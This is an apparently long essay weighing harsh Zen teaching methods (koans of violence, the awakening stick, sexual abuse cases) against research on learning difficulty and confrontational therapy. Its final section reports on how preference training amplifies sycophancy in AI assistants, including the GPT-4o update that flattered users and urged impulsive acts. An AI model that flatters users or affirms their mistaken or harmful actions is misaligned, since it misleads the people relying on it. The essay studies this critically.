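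In his sermons, Bankei told large audiences that everyone is born with what he called the unborn Buddha-mind. As proof, he said that if a crow cawed behind them while they listened, they would recognise it without trying to hear it. A priest advised him to liven up these talks with stories of the old masters. In *The Zen Sermons of Bankei Yotaku*, Bankei says that this would be like feeding people poison, and that he does not need the stories because he can comment directly on his listeners and their concerns.

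Bankei distrusted hardship because of his own experience. As a young man he sat on sharp rocks for up to seven days without food. He meditated until his skin tore and bled, and later he coughed up blood and expected to die. He then realised that the unborn had been taking care of everything and that all his effort had been for nothing. The damage to his health lasted into old age. He wanted his listeners to reach the same understanding while sitting comfortably on the mats, and worried that young men who heard his story would think they had to copy it.

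A priest asked Bankei how other people could awaken without arduous practice, when he and the old masters had awakened through it. Bankei compared himself to a traveller who climbs down into a valley and brings back water for his thirsty companions. The water quenches their thirst as well as his. The comparison holds only if one person can pass awakening to another as easily as water, which Guishan denied when he refused to explain to Xiangyan. Bankei could not know what would have happened without his ordeal, just as Xiangyan could not know what an explanation would have done.

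Bankei could still frustrate a student. A village headman named Kantarō noticed that Bankei always greeted him by asking, "Has Kantarō come?" He told a friend that this time he would answer, "Who says that?" When they arrived, Bankei greeted the friend and ignored Kantarō, who then asked Bankei how he was feeling. "Who says that?" said Bankei. Kantarō had no other reply ready. Linji's attendant Lepu was hit for a similar failure, whereas Kantarō was only embarrassed.

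Bankei wasn't consistent about blows, though. In one dialogue he calls the staff and the shout the expedient means of good masters, each suited to its occasion, and in another he strikes a priest who has worked on the same koan for thirty years. He seems to object mainly to teachers who use a method because a famous man once used it. He was stricter with ordinary householders, telling them it was wrong to hit their servants or say outrageous things to them, even though the servants were paid. He said a child may forgive a harsh scolding because it comes from a parent, but a servant will resent it much more. If he is right, a teacher who hits a student is relying on a bond that the student may not feel.

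### The cat and the finger

In two well-known koans the teacher does much worse than hit someone. In the first, the monks of the east and west halls are quarrelling over a cat. Nanquan Puyuan (749–834), a student of Mazu, picks it up and says he will spare it if anyone can speak. Nobody speaks, and he cuts the cat in two. Later he tells his student Zhaozhou, who takes off a sandal, puts it on his head and walks out. Nanquan says Zhaozhou would have saved the cat.

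Commentators usually defend Nanquan by saying he cut through the attachment and arguing that divided the monks. Yuanwu, in the *Blue Cliff Record*, says that Nanquan never really cut the cat, and that the story has nothing to do with cutting or not cutting. This reading clears Nanquan of blame, but it also turns the event into a figure of speech.

Dōgen takes Nanquan's killing of the cat literally. He calls it a manifestation of the Buddha's teaching and says students ought to awaken as soon as they hear of it. His disciple Ejō asks whether it was a crime, and Dōgen says it was. Ejō then asks how anyone could be free of such a crime, and Dōgen answers that the Buddha's action and the criminal action are separate but occur in one act. He adds that it is better not to use such a method. He says that in Nanquan's place he would have let the cat go and announced that the monks had already spoken.

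That alternative weakens the defence, since Nanquan could have surprised the monks just as much by releasing the cat. The precept against killing covers animals, and skillful means is supposed to benefit whoever is subjected to it. The cat could learn nothing from being killed, and no monk awakens in the story either. Dōgen at least still considers the killing a crime, even if it taught a lesson.

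The second story is the third case in *Wumen's Gate*. The master Juzhi answers every question by holding up one finger. A visitor asks Juzhi's boy attendant what his master teaches, and the boy holds up a finger too. Juzhi hears of this and cuts the boy's finger off with a knife. As the boy runs away screaming, Juzhi calls to him. The boy turns his head, Juzhi holds up a finger, and the boy awakens.

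A defender can say that Juzhi was correcting imitation, the fault Xinghua complained about. The boy had the gesture without the understanding behind it, so Juzhi took the gesture away, much as Linji hit students on whatever part of themselves they relied on. The boy awakened, so by the tradition's own standard the method worked.

But the boy hadn't asked Juzhi for anything. He was a child in Juzhi's care and could hardly have left. If he had just gone on screaming, even a teacher with perfect judgement could not have given the finger back. The boy awakened when Juzhi called him and he turned around, and Juzhi could have tried calling him first. The reason for the punishment is also somewhat weak, because Juzhi had copied the gesture himself. He awakened when his teacher Tianlong held up a finger, and on his deathbed he said he had used Tianlong's one-finger Chan all his life without exhausting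 it.

Both stories may be inventions, but teachers have had students work on them for centuries. A student trying to see Nanquan's point has a strong incentive to stop thinking about what happened to the cat.

### What was supposed to limit a teacher

Outside the stories, monks lived under rules, including the precepts they had taken at ordination. The notes to Dōgen's talks quote a question from a Chan monastic code: how could anyone who does not keep away from evil deeds become a buddha? The older Buddhist code makes it an offence for a monk to hit another monk in anger. Dōgen's ban on hatred is similar and has the same loophole, since a teacher can always say that he wasn't angry.

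An applicant to a Japanese Rinzai monastery must also go through an ordeal to be admitted. He bows at the entrance, a monk tells him there is no room, and he stays there bent over his luggage, usually for a day or two. Someone may throw him out from time to time. He then sits alone in a small room for several more days before the monks accept him. By the end he knows roughly what kind of place it is and has had many chances to go home, so his consent is better informed than that of a visitor who walks into a city meditation centre. But the ordeal also turns away people who dislike such treatment, so the gratitude of those who stayed is poor evidence of how the treatment would affect anybody else.

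Monks could also leave. In Chan literature they constantly travel from one teacher to another, and a monk who had become an abbot could publicly name the master whose heir he was. Xinghua studied with two other teachers after Linji and credited one of them, Dajue, with making him understand the beatings that Linji had received, but he still offered his incense to Linji. Terebess Online also has the story of Kebin, a monk whom Xinghua hit, fined five strings of cash to pay for everybody's dinner, and expelled. Kebin went to live on a mountain and later declared himself Xinghua's heir. By then he was out of Xinghua's reach and could presumably have named someone else, so his declaration is better evidence than thanks given on the spot.

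However, only monks who became abbots could make such a declaration. Monks who left in disgust either told other people or told no one. Leaving is also harder for some students than for others. Many trainees in modern Japan are the sons of temple priests and must train in a monastery for a time before they can take over the family temple. A Western student may have given up a job and a home to live near the only teacher he trusts.

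### The stick in the meditation hall

When a Zen student is hit today, it is most likely with the awakening stick (*keisaku* in Rinzai, *kyōsaku* in Sōtō), a flat piece of hardwood that a monitor carries up and down the rows during meditation. Foulk, in *The Stick in Zen Theory and Practice*, explains that sitters may ask for a blow on the shoulders by putting their palms together as the monitor passes. They usually ask because they are sleepy or because their legs hurt and they want a distraction. These aims are much more modest than awakening, and sitters can tell within a minute whether the blow has worked.

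Requests for the stick aren't always voluntary. If someone is nodding or slumping, the monitor taps him to signal that he should "request" a blow. In the Rinzai monastery where Foulk trained in the mid-1970s, the monitors showed respect for earnest monks by hitting them hard and often, and ignored the laggards or gave them little taps. Nobody explained the stick or complained about it. A monk who asked for it there may have wanted to stay awake, or he may have wanted to be seen as serious.

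According to Foulk, the "thirty blows" come from the law courts, as does the word koan. A medieval Chinese magistrate could sentence a man to a set number of strokes on the spot. This fits the view that a blow displays the master's authority, but Foulk adds that such blows in the literature are as much a rhetorical device as a record of what anyone did.

His essay appeared in the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* with short pieces by people who had used the stick or felt it. One of them, Sallie Tisdale, belongs to a community in Portland, Oregon, that uses it only during retreats and only on people who ask. She shook the first time she carried it. Another contributor, Lawrence Shainberg, had just heard his teacher explain that a monitor must strike without ego or aggression. As he walked the rows, he felt personally rejected by everyone who didn't ask, and when a newcomer finally did, he hit the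 man's shoulders as if hitting a baseball. The role seems to have encouraged the feelings he was supposed to leave out of it.

San Francisco Zen Center gave up the stick after its abbot put it away during the Gulf War of 1991 as a gesture towards peace. Norman Fischer, who was co-abbot when he wrote about it, had often asked for the stick and found it invigorating. But he also remembers monitors who missed more often than others and were "subject to minor fits of sadism", and newcomers who heard what sounded like gunshots behind them and had no idea why. Fischer says that the hall now feels friendlier and that people rarely fall asleep. He suspects that the stick had been making them sleepier, because discipline from outside deadens the spirit. This is one man's impression of one hall, and other things may have changed there too, but he noticed no loss of wakefulness, which is the benefit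 people usually claim for the stick.

Some teachers would see a contradiction in using the stick only on students who ask for it. Deshimaru, a Japanese teacher who worked in France, said the stick was most effective for those who didn't want it. He may have been right about some students, but a monitor who believes this has no reason to stop when a student objects.

### How "for your own good" silenced complaints

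Joshu Sasaki, a Rinzai master, came to Los Angeles from Japan in 1962 and taught there for about fifty years. In November 2012 Eshu Martin, a Zen priest and former student of his, published an open letter accusing him of decades of sexual misconduct. An independent council of Zen teachers collected testimony and reported in January 2013 that Sasaki had groped and sexually harassed female students over many years. The council called this an open secret and had reports that people who spoke out were silenced, exiled or ridiculed. Sasaki's senior students acknowledged that they had struggled with his misconduct for a significant part of his American career.

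Mark Oppenheimer and Ian Lovett covered the inquiry for the *New York Times* in February 2013 and reported how people around Sasaki had explained his behaviour. One woman said he fondled her in the private koan interview, and she wondered whether this was teaching. She said she told a monk, who believed that it was, for particular women. The theory in Sasaki's circle was that such contact could check a woman's overly strong ego. Another former student said Sasaki told her that true love was giving yourself to everything.

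This excuse rests on the same reasoning as the defence of Huangbo's blows: the teacher sees what the student needs, the treatment feels bad because it attacks her attachment to herself, and her objection shows how attached she is. Once the people around her accept this, nothing she says will count as a complaint. The interview made things worse because she was alone with him, and because students expect to leave such meetings upset and confused.

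The Zen teacher Eido Shimano led the Zen Studies Society in New York from the 1960s. The American teacher Robert Aitken had kept papers since 1964 about Shimano's conduct with women students, but the society kept Shimano for more than four decades. In 2010, after a student disclosed a sexual relationship with him, Shimano left the society's board in July and retired as abbot in December. The society then brought in outside consultants and adopted new ethical rules. Aitken didn't make his suspicions public until the last years of his life, which is troubling because he was an established teacher with much less to fear than a student.

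In *Means of Authorization* (1999), Stuart Lachs, a long-time American practitioner, had already described how this could happen. Because Zen institutions present the master as an heir to the lineage, students assume that he acts from an insight they lack, and they distrust their own judgement when he does something that would look wrong in anybody else. Lachs argues that institutions grant the title for many reasons, and that it does not guarantee the insight or character that students take it to show. Zen teachers disagree about whether a master has to be awakened, but knowing the answer would not help a student in difficulty, since she has no way to test whether her own master is. Senior students might have been better able to judge Sasaki or Shimano, but they owed their own standing to these teachers.

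These were cases of sexual abuse, so we can't use them to estimate how often a shout or a blow hurts a student. Teachers with gentle manners have abused students too. The cases are relevant because the perpetrators and the people around them could defend the abuse with an argument their community already knew from admired stories, that a teacher may help a student by doing what she doesn't want.

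### When meditation itself goes wrong

Students can also be harmed without any misconduct, and the teacher's response then matters a great deal. For *The Varieties of Contemplative Experience* (2017), Lindahl, Fisher, Cooper and colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhists from the Zen, Theravada and Tibetan traditions who had had difficulties with meditation, along with 32 meditation teachers and other experts. They identified 59 kinds of experience, including changes in perception, emotion and the sense of self. About four in five of the meditators reported fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia. The difficulties lasted from days to years.

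Lindahl and colleagues chose people because they had had difficulties, so the figures don't show how common such difficulties are among meditators in general. They also didn't compare students of confrontational teachers with students of gentle ones. Many of the people they interviewed practised in traditions that don't use shouting, and some had run into difficulties on quiet retreats. The study therefore can't show whether confrontation causes these experiences.

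The interviews are more informative about how teachers responded. Some meditators found a teacher who recognised the problem, reassured them and changed their practice. Others had teachers who didn't understand the problem, dismissed it, or told them to carry on. A teacher who has learned from Dahui to treat distress as a sign of progress may easily encourage someone to continue when they need to stop meditating and see a doctor.

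## Does discomfort help people learn, and does harshness add anything?

Dahui told students that feeling stifled was a sign of progress. We can't tell from the Chan texts how often he was right, but researchers have tested more modest claims of this kind on physics students, schoolchildren and people with drinking problems. None of the researchers measured awakening, and a Zen teacher could fairly object that awakening is different from passing a physics test. The experiments are still relevant because people who defend the Chan methods rely on some general beliefs about people, for example that students misjudge what is helping them and that a rough teacher can reach someone a polite one can't.

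### Learning more while feeling it less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an unusually well-controlled test of whether students can tell how much they are learning. The study involved 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of term, the researchers randomly divided each course between two rooms. In one room, an instructor gave a polished lecture on static equilibrium and solved sample problems while the students filled in the answers. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and helping. The students then saw the same full solutions. The rooms swapped methods at the next class, which was on fluids. Both rooms had identical handouts, and the person who wrote the tests had not seen the teaching materials.

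The students who tried the problems first scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test, so their average student did better than about two thirds of the lecture group. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also thought less of the instruction and were less keen to have all their physics classes taught that way.

The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fourteen mentioned frustration and confusion in the active classes, and fifteen found those classes disjointed. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for their own understanding. In support of this, they found that students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately.

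This frustration was mild compared with Guishan's refusal. The instructor spent about half of each active class giving short explanations, so no one stayed stuck for long. The students also took the test as soon as the class ended, so the result doesn't show what they remembered a month later.

*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised crossover trial in which, contrary to the Harvard result, medical students felt they had learned more in the active session. The paper suggests that students with a degree and a year of medical school behind them may be better at judging their own learning. A survey in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* is closer to the Harvard result. About 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared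 with 77% in classes with little, although the classes may have differed in other ways too. A student's feeling of having learned nothing is therefore weak evidence that a teacher is bad, and no evidence that the teacher is good.

At the start of another course, an instructor spent twenty minutes telling students that active learning works but often feels as if it doesn't. By the end of the semester, over 65% said their feelings about its effectiveness had improved. There was no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds anyway. But explaining the purpose of the struggle evidently didn't ruin it. This matters because Chan teachers often withheld the reason for treating a student as they did, as well as the answer to the student's question.

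Student ratings can also mislead over a longer period. The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random and requires follow-on courses, so researchers can compare how different professors' students do later. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) found that student evaluations predicted achievement in the professor's own course but poorly predicted achievement in later ones. When a professor's students did especially well in the first mathematics course, they tended to do worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of more experienced professors tended to do worse in the first course and better in later ones. Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, notes that the data covered more than 10,000 students and that the negative correlation between early and later results was small.

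Carrell and West did not measure frustration, so their study does not show that the professors who helped most were the ones who frustrated their students. Newer professors may have taught more closely to the first exam. The study is more useful as a model of how to check a teacher, because it measured students' later performance rather than relying on a later opinion, such as the one Xiangyan gave when he thanked Guishan years afterwards.

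### Which difficulties are worth having

In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down while they practise but improve what they can remember or use later. Examples are spreading practice over time, mixing different kinds of problem, and trying to recall something instead of rereading it. Bjork distinguishes performance, which a teacher can see during the lesson, from learning, which shows up only after a delay.

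In Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), some students studied a passage in four sessions, while others studied it in one session and tried to recall it in three more. Five minutes later, the students who had only studied remembered more. A week later, they remembered about 40% of the passage, while those who had practiced recalling it remembered about 61%. The students who had only studied had been more confident that they would remember it.

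A difficulty is desirable only if it makes the learner do useful mental work. Bjork has stressed that the learner must also have the knowledge and skill to deal with it. Some difficulties only add effort. One experiment, which Deslauriers and colleagues cite, seemed to show that students learned more from text in a hard-to-read font. Xie, Zhou and Liu pooled the research on such text in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (2018) and found practically no benefit.

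Productive failure is closer to a koan because the student is supposed to fail. The learning scientist Manu Kapur developed it for classrooms. Before teaching the standard deviation, a teacher might ask students to find a way to measure which of several footballers scores most consistently. They try averages, graphs and ranges, and usually don't find the standard formula. The teacher then shows where each attempt fails and teaches the formula. By then the students have tried what they already knew and seen why it isn't enough, so the explanation answers a question they have.

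Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who attempted problems before instruction did better on conceptual understanding and on applying ideas to new problems than students who had the instruction first. The average advantage was 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), which means an average student in the problem-first group would outscore about 64% of the other group. In lessons that followed Kapur's design closely, the advantage was between 0.37 and 0.58.

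Giving students problems before instruction made almost no difference to how well they carried out procedures (−0.03). Children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better with instruction first. So did students learning general skills, such as how to design a fair experiment, possibly because they can't tell from the task itself when they have gone wrong. A monk can't tell this from a koan either, so he depends on the roshi's verdict.

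These averages deserve some caution. Kapur was evaluating a method he had invented, and about half of the comparisons did not assign individual students at random. Three quarters of the comparisons concerned mathematics or physics. Sinha and Kapur also acknowledge work suggesting that the advantage may shrink as the material gets more complex. After allowing for publication bias, they estimate a true effect of 0.87, which is odd because such corrections usually lower the estimate. Their correction uses only statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer number.

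All the students in these studies received instruction, and only its timing in the lesson varied, so the results do not support leaving someone to fail. One of the best predictors of a large benefit was whether the teacher built on the students' own attempts afterwards. In Kapur's design, teachers are also meant to tell students that it is fine not to solve the problem and encourage them to keep trying. Most Rinzai monks leave before they reach the equivalent stage of instruction, and Xiangyan got no instruction after Guishan refused him.

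Dahui's objection to hints doesn't get much support either. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* combines 118 comparisons from 33 articles, some of which tested the effect of helping students during the initial struggle. Help made no significant difference (0.08 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero), so neither giving hints nor withholding them did obvious damage in these lessons.

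### What happens when the teacher is hostile

The best evidence on harshness comes from American addiction treatment, because none of the students in these experiments had a teacher who insulted them. For decades, American addiction counsellors shouted at clients in the belief that it helped. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) traces much of the practice to Synanon, a community that Charles Dederich founded in California in 1958. In group sessions called "the Game", members attacked and ridiculed one another to strip away their defences. The theory, much like Hisamatsu's explanation of Huangbo's blows, was that addicts had an immature character behind a wall of denial, and that only a "dynamite charge" could break through.

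The practice changed as it spread. At Synanon, everyone gave and received the abuse, and members lived together and supported one another intensely. Later counsellors confronted clients who could not confront them back, including teenagers, people with severe mental illness and people in court-ordered treatment. David Deitch, a leader in the movement, complained that the Game had turned into little more than a "verbal fistfight". Linji's practice of hitting students could change in the same way outside a monastery.

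In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up and randomly assigned them to a confrontational counsellor, an empathic counsellor who let the client lead, or a waiting list. Overall, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks, and the improvement lasted for a year. According to White and Miller, clients in the empathic group cut their drinking by 69% and those in the confrontational group by 41%, but the difference was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

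The researchers also coded tapes of the sessions and found that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. The trial became well known for this finding. The correlation was 0.65, which is very strong for a single behaviour, but it doesn't establish that confrontation made clients drink more. The researchers randomised the counselling style, not the number of confrontations, and a counsellor may well confront a client more when that client is arguing or already drinking heavily.

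There is better evidence that confrontation causes resistance. White and Miller cite an experiment by Patterson and Forgatch (1985) in which counsellors switched between confrontational and supportive styles within a session, and the same client's resistance rose with confrontation and fell with support. In the 1993 trial, more resistance predicted a worse outcome. White and Miller think this explains why counsellors believed in the wall of denial for so long. When people became defensive after being accused, counsellors took the defensiveness as proof of their theory and pushed harder. A Zen teacher who treats a student's objection as a sign of the student's self-attachment can make the same mistake.

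An earlier study randomly assigned problem drinkers to nine counsellors who all delivered the same behavioural treatment. Supervisors ranked the counsellors by empathy. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* reports that the ranking predicted about two thirds of the variation in drinking six months later (a correlation of 0.82). That figure could easily be too high with only nine counsellors, but the supervisors ranked them before anyone knew the results.

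White and Miller found no trial in four decades of research that showed persuasive evidence of a benefit from confrontational therapy. In one study, four times as many people dropped out of a confrontational group as out of a behavioural one. In another, 137 older patients were randomly assigned to a ward where empathic staff tried to build their self-esteem or to one where they were confronted with their failures. A year later, the abstinence rate was more than twice as high among patients from the empathic ward.

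White and Miller are not neutral reviewers, since Miller helped develop motivational interviewing, the gentler method they recommend, and ran several of the trials. Many of the other trials were small and found no significant difference. These results are better evidence that harshness added nothing measurable than that it always does damage. Confrontational treatments also differed from the alternatives in both content and tone, so a bad result doesn't always show that the tone was responsible.

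The review is still useful because White and Miller separate two meanings of "confront". They approve of a counsellor trying to make a client face a fact about his life, but not of the counsellor being aggressive toward him. For instance, they mention that heavy drinkers drank less after receiving a letter that compared their drinking with other people's. Such a letter can be a serious challenge without containing any insults.

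### Who gets hurt, and who notices

Most of these trials counted drinks or arrests. Morton Lieberman, Irvin Yalom and Matthew Miles looked for lasting psychological injury as well, in *Encounter Groups: First Facts* (1973). Encounter groups were small, intense meetings where people sought personal growth through honesty, strong feeling and confrontation. The researchers asked eighteen well-known leaders in the San Francisco area each to run a thirty-hour group for Stanford students in their own style. They counted sixteen of the 209 students who took part as casualties, meaning that the group had done them harm that lasted for months.

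Most leadership styles produced similar results, but White and Miller report that the aggressive, confrontational leader had an unusually high number of harmful outcomes. Students gained most from leaders who cared about them and helped them make sense of what was happening. A moderate amount of emotional stimulation worked better than a large amount. In *Effective Leadership in Small Groups Designed to Teach Interpersonal Communication Skills*, Runyan later found more support for the importance of caring.

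Leaders were also poor at recognising casualties in their own groups, and other members identified them much more reliably. If Chan masters were like these leaders, they may have been poor judges of their own results.

The sixteen casualties were spread across several styles, and each style had only a few leaders, so one reckless leader could have made a whole style look dangerous. William Schutz, a prominent encounter leader, attacked the study in *Not Encounter and Certainly Not Facts* (1975). Even so, the researchers found harm among healthy students who had volunteered for a fairly short experience with respected leaders.

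A teacher can criticize students' work without causing this harm. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues asked 44 seventh-grade students, half Black and half white, to write an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers marked the essays critically. The researchers then randomly attached one of two notes to each essay. One said the teacher had high expectations and knew the student could meet them, and the other said only that the comments were there to give feedback. Students could choose to revise their essays.

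About 70% of Black students revised after the encouraging note, compared with 17% after the plain one. Among white students, the figures were 87% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few students. In a second experiment, all the students had to revise, and the encouraging note led to better final drafts. The researchers thought the encouraging note worked by removing a reason for mistrust, since a Black student may wonder whether a white teacher's criticism reflects prejudice. The benefits were largest among Black students who trusted their school least.

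The first experiment had only about eleven students in each group, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The design is more instructive, because every student got the same kind of criticism and only what they could infer about the teacher's motive changed. Dayu gave Linji much the same information about Huangbo's motive when he called Huangbo a grandmother. The experiment shows that students may act on criticism more often when they know the critic believes in them. It had no group that received insults, so it can't show how much harm an insult would have done.

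### Could a shock do what patience can't?

A defender of Linji could accept all of this and say it misses Linji's point. Productive failure helps a student build on what he already knows, whereas Linji thought his students' knowledge was in their way. A patient tutor might only have added to Xiangyan's ten replies. On this view, some people are so sure of themselves that they treat every gentle challenge as a chance to be clever, and only a shock will interrupt them.

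Psychologists have some evidence that surprise helps people learn. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in their answers, and then gave them the correct ones. On a later test, people were more likely to have corrected mistakes they had been sure about than mistakes they had only guessed at. This seems to be partly because people pay more attention to a correction they didn't expect. Suddenly discovering a mistake can therefore help people learn, but the people in this study discovered theirs by reading the correct answer, without any harshness.

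According to Yalom (1995), in *Group Therapy and the Encounter Group*, early encounter group trainers took the idea of "unfreezing" from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. In unfreezing, a group removes the usual titles and rules and challenges what its members believe about themselves. Yalom says this was extremely uncomfortable, and that people could tolerate it only if they experienced the group as a safe refuge. This is a clinician's observation rather than a trial result, but Yalom made safety a condition even though he thought the discomfort was necessary.

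Psychiatrists have tested shock more directly by filming patients who were drunk or in withdrawal and showing them the film once they were sober. In the 1950s the French psychiatrist Carrère, who invented the method, reported that 45% of 65 patients had stayed abstinent, but he had no control group. In the first randomised trial, 56% of the patients who watched themselves dropped out, compared with 10% of the controls, and everyone who had seen their film relapsed soon after discharge. White and Miller describe several later trials that also found no benefit.

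By contrast, a Romanian trial by Mihai and colleagues (2007) found that patients relapsed significantly less often than the control group after watching recordings of themselves in delirium tremens, the confusion and hallucinations that can follow when a heavy drinker stops. This is probably the best evidence for shock in the addiction research, although the doctor who gave the treatment also collected the follow-up data and knew which patients had received it. It is poor evidence for harshness, because the doctor sat with each patient and explained the symptoms.

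A shock can also do harm when nobody is rude. Courts in the United States have sent drunk drivers to panels where people whose relatives had died in crashes spoke to them. The speakers were not there to abuse them, and many offenders left feeling ashamed and guilty, as the organisers presumably hoped. When judges assigned offenders at random, the panels made no difference to first offenders, and repeat offenders who attended were more likely to offend again.

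No one has run such a trial on monks in training, like Linji. An average can also hide a few people whom only a shock would help. But a teacher would need to identify them beforehand, and the trials are more useful for recognising people who should not be treated harshly. In a Canadian study of 100 offenders that White and Miller describe, confrontational group therapy had no overall benefit, and participants with low self-esteem went on to commit more crimes than similar people who had not had the therapy. Huangbo might have had trouble telling Linji, discouraged after the third blow, apart from someone with low self-esteem.

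## Why do assistants trained on approval avoid frustrating the user?

Developers of AI assistants ask users to rate the answers they receive and use those ratings to shape how the assistant answers everybody else, whereas nobody asked Linji to rate Huangbo's teaching after Huangbo had struck him three times.

### From comparisons to rewards

An assistant such as ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. On its own, a language model makes a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" named George W. Bush and then rambled about governors, executive orders and the calendar. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

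In part of this further training, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. In one of Lambert's illustrations, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells him he'll be fine and should stop overthinking it. A warmer one says this sounds stressful, and suggests a quick practice run and then some rest. The advice is similar, so a rater would mostly be choosing between tones. Lambert thinks preference training works largely on style, and he credits it with the warm, engaging answers people now expect.

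People can't rate every reply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each reply a number, r, called its reward. In the usual version, two replies A and B get rewards that fit this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the rewards. If the rewards are equal, it predicts that half of the raters will prefer A. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% will, and if it is higher by 2, 88%.

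Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies earn high rewards. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, because the reward model is only a rough stand-in for what people want, and a language model can drift a long way in pursuit of its errors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem. The trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to

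starting probability × exp(reward ÷ penalty weight)

A low penalty weight allows the model to move further.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. Before training, it does each half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply, the reward gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model's odds of agreeing are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it agrees about 98% of the time.

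The trained model hardly ever gives the reply that 40% of the raters wanted. With a penalty weight of 1, it would have agreed with mistaken users 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred agreement, and with a weight of 0.5, 69% of the time. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. At the weight of 0.1, a model that started out agreeing with only 5% of mistaken users would end up agreeing with about 75% of them.

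Guishan's refusal to explain would fare much worse. Suppose nine in ten raters preferred a clear explanation to being told they would curse the teacher for explaining. With the same starting point and penalty, the trained model would refuse about once in 3.5 billion replies, which is too rarely for anyone to find out whether refusing helps users.

These figures assume that there are only two replies, each with a fixed reward, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training has reached its exact optimum. The weight of 0.1 is only an example. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and that real training only approximates that optimum. Developers also combine several rewards, and a reward for accuracy could cancel the one for agreement.

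By the same calculation, if 60% of raters preferred the correction, the model would correct people 98% of the time. The result therefore depends on which reply most raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it is more supportive or saves face, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the mistake. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, as when users click thumbs up or thumbs down. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that a company can't detect by checking whether they agree with one another.

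Approval doesn't always favour agreement, though. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a user's objection to a correct answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting replies scored higher for the rest. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others.

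This supports their explanation, but all the questions had right answers that a rater could look up. A rater can't look up whether someone should leave his job, so even one who wants to be fair may have little to judge the reply by except how it feels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

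The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Extending the example above shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores the correcting reply 0.5 higher, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 0.41 higher. The model agrees about 28% of the time. If developers halve the weight of the main signal and change nothing else, it agrees about 83% of the time.

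Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It chose the users' approval over the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model with behaviour problems even if users liked it. In a statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

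This is the company's own early assessment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the shift the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback caused. The episode is better evidence about the tests, because OpenAI had favourable ratings for a model that it withdrew within days.

### What people liked, and what it did to them

The April update was an extreme case, but ordinary assistants have also told users they were right more often than people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that AI models affirmed the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than human respondents did. Cheng and Jurafsky (2025) reported nearly the same figure for 11 models in an earlier version. Developers have released many new models since then, so the number may not describe current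 assistants.

According to Neuroscience News, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Strangers who enjoy judging these posts may be harsher than a friend would be, which would make the models look more lenient. But the models also affirmed people who described deceiving or harming someone, which few friends would reliably do.

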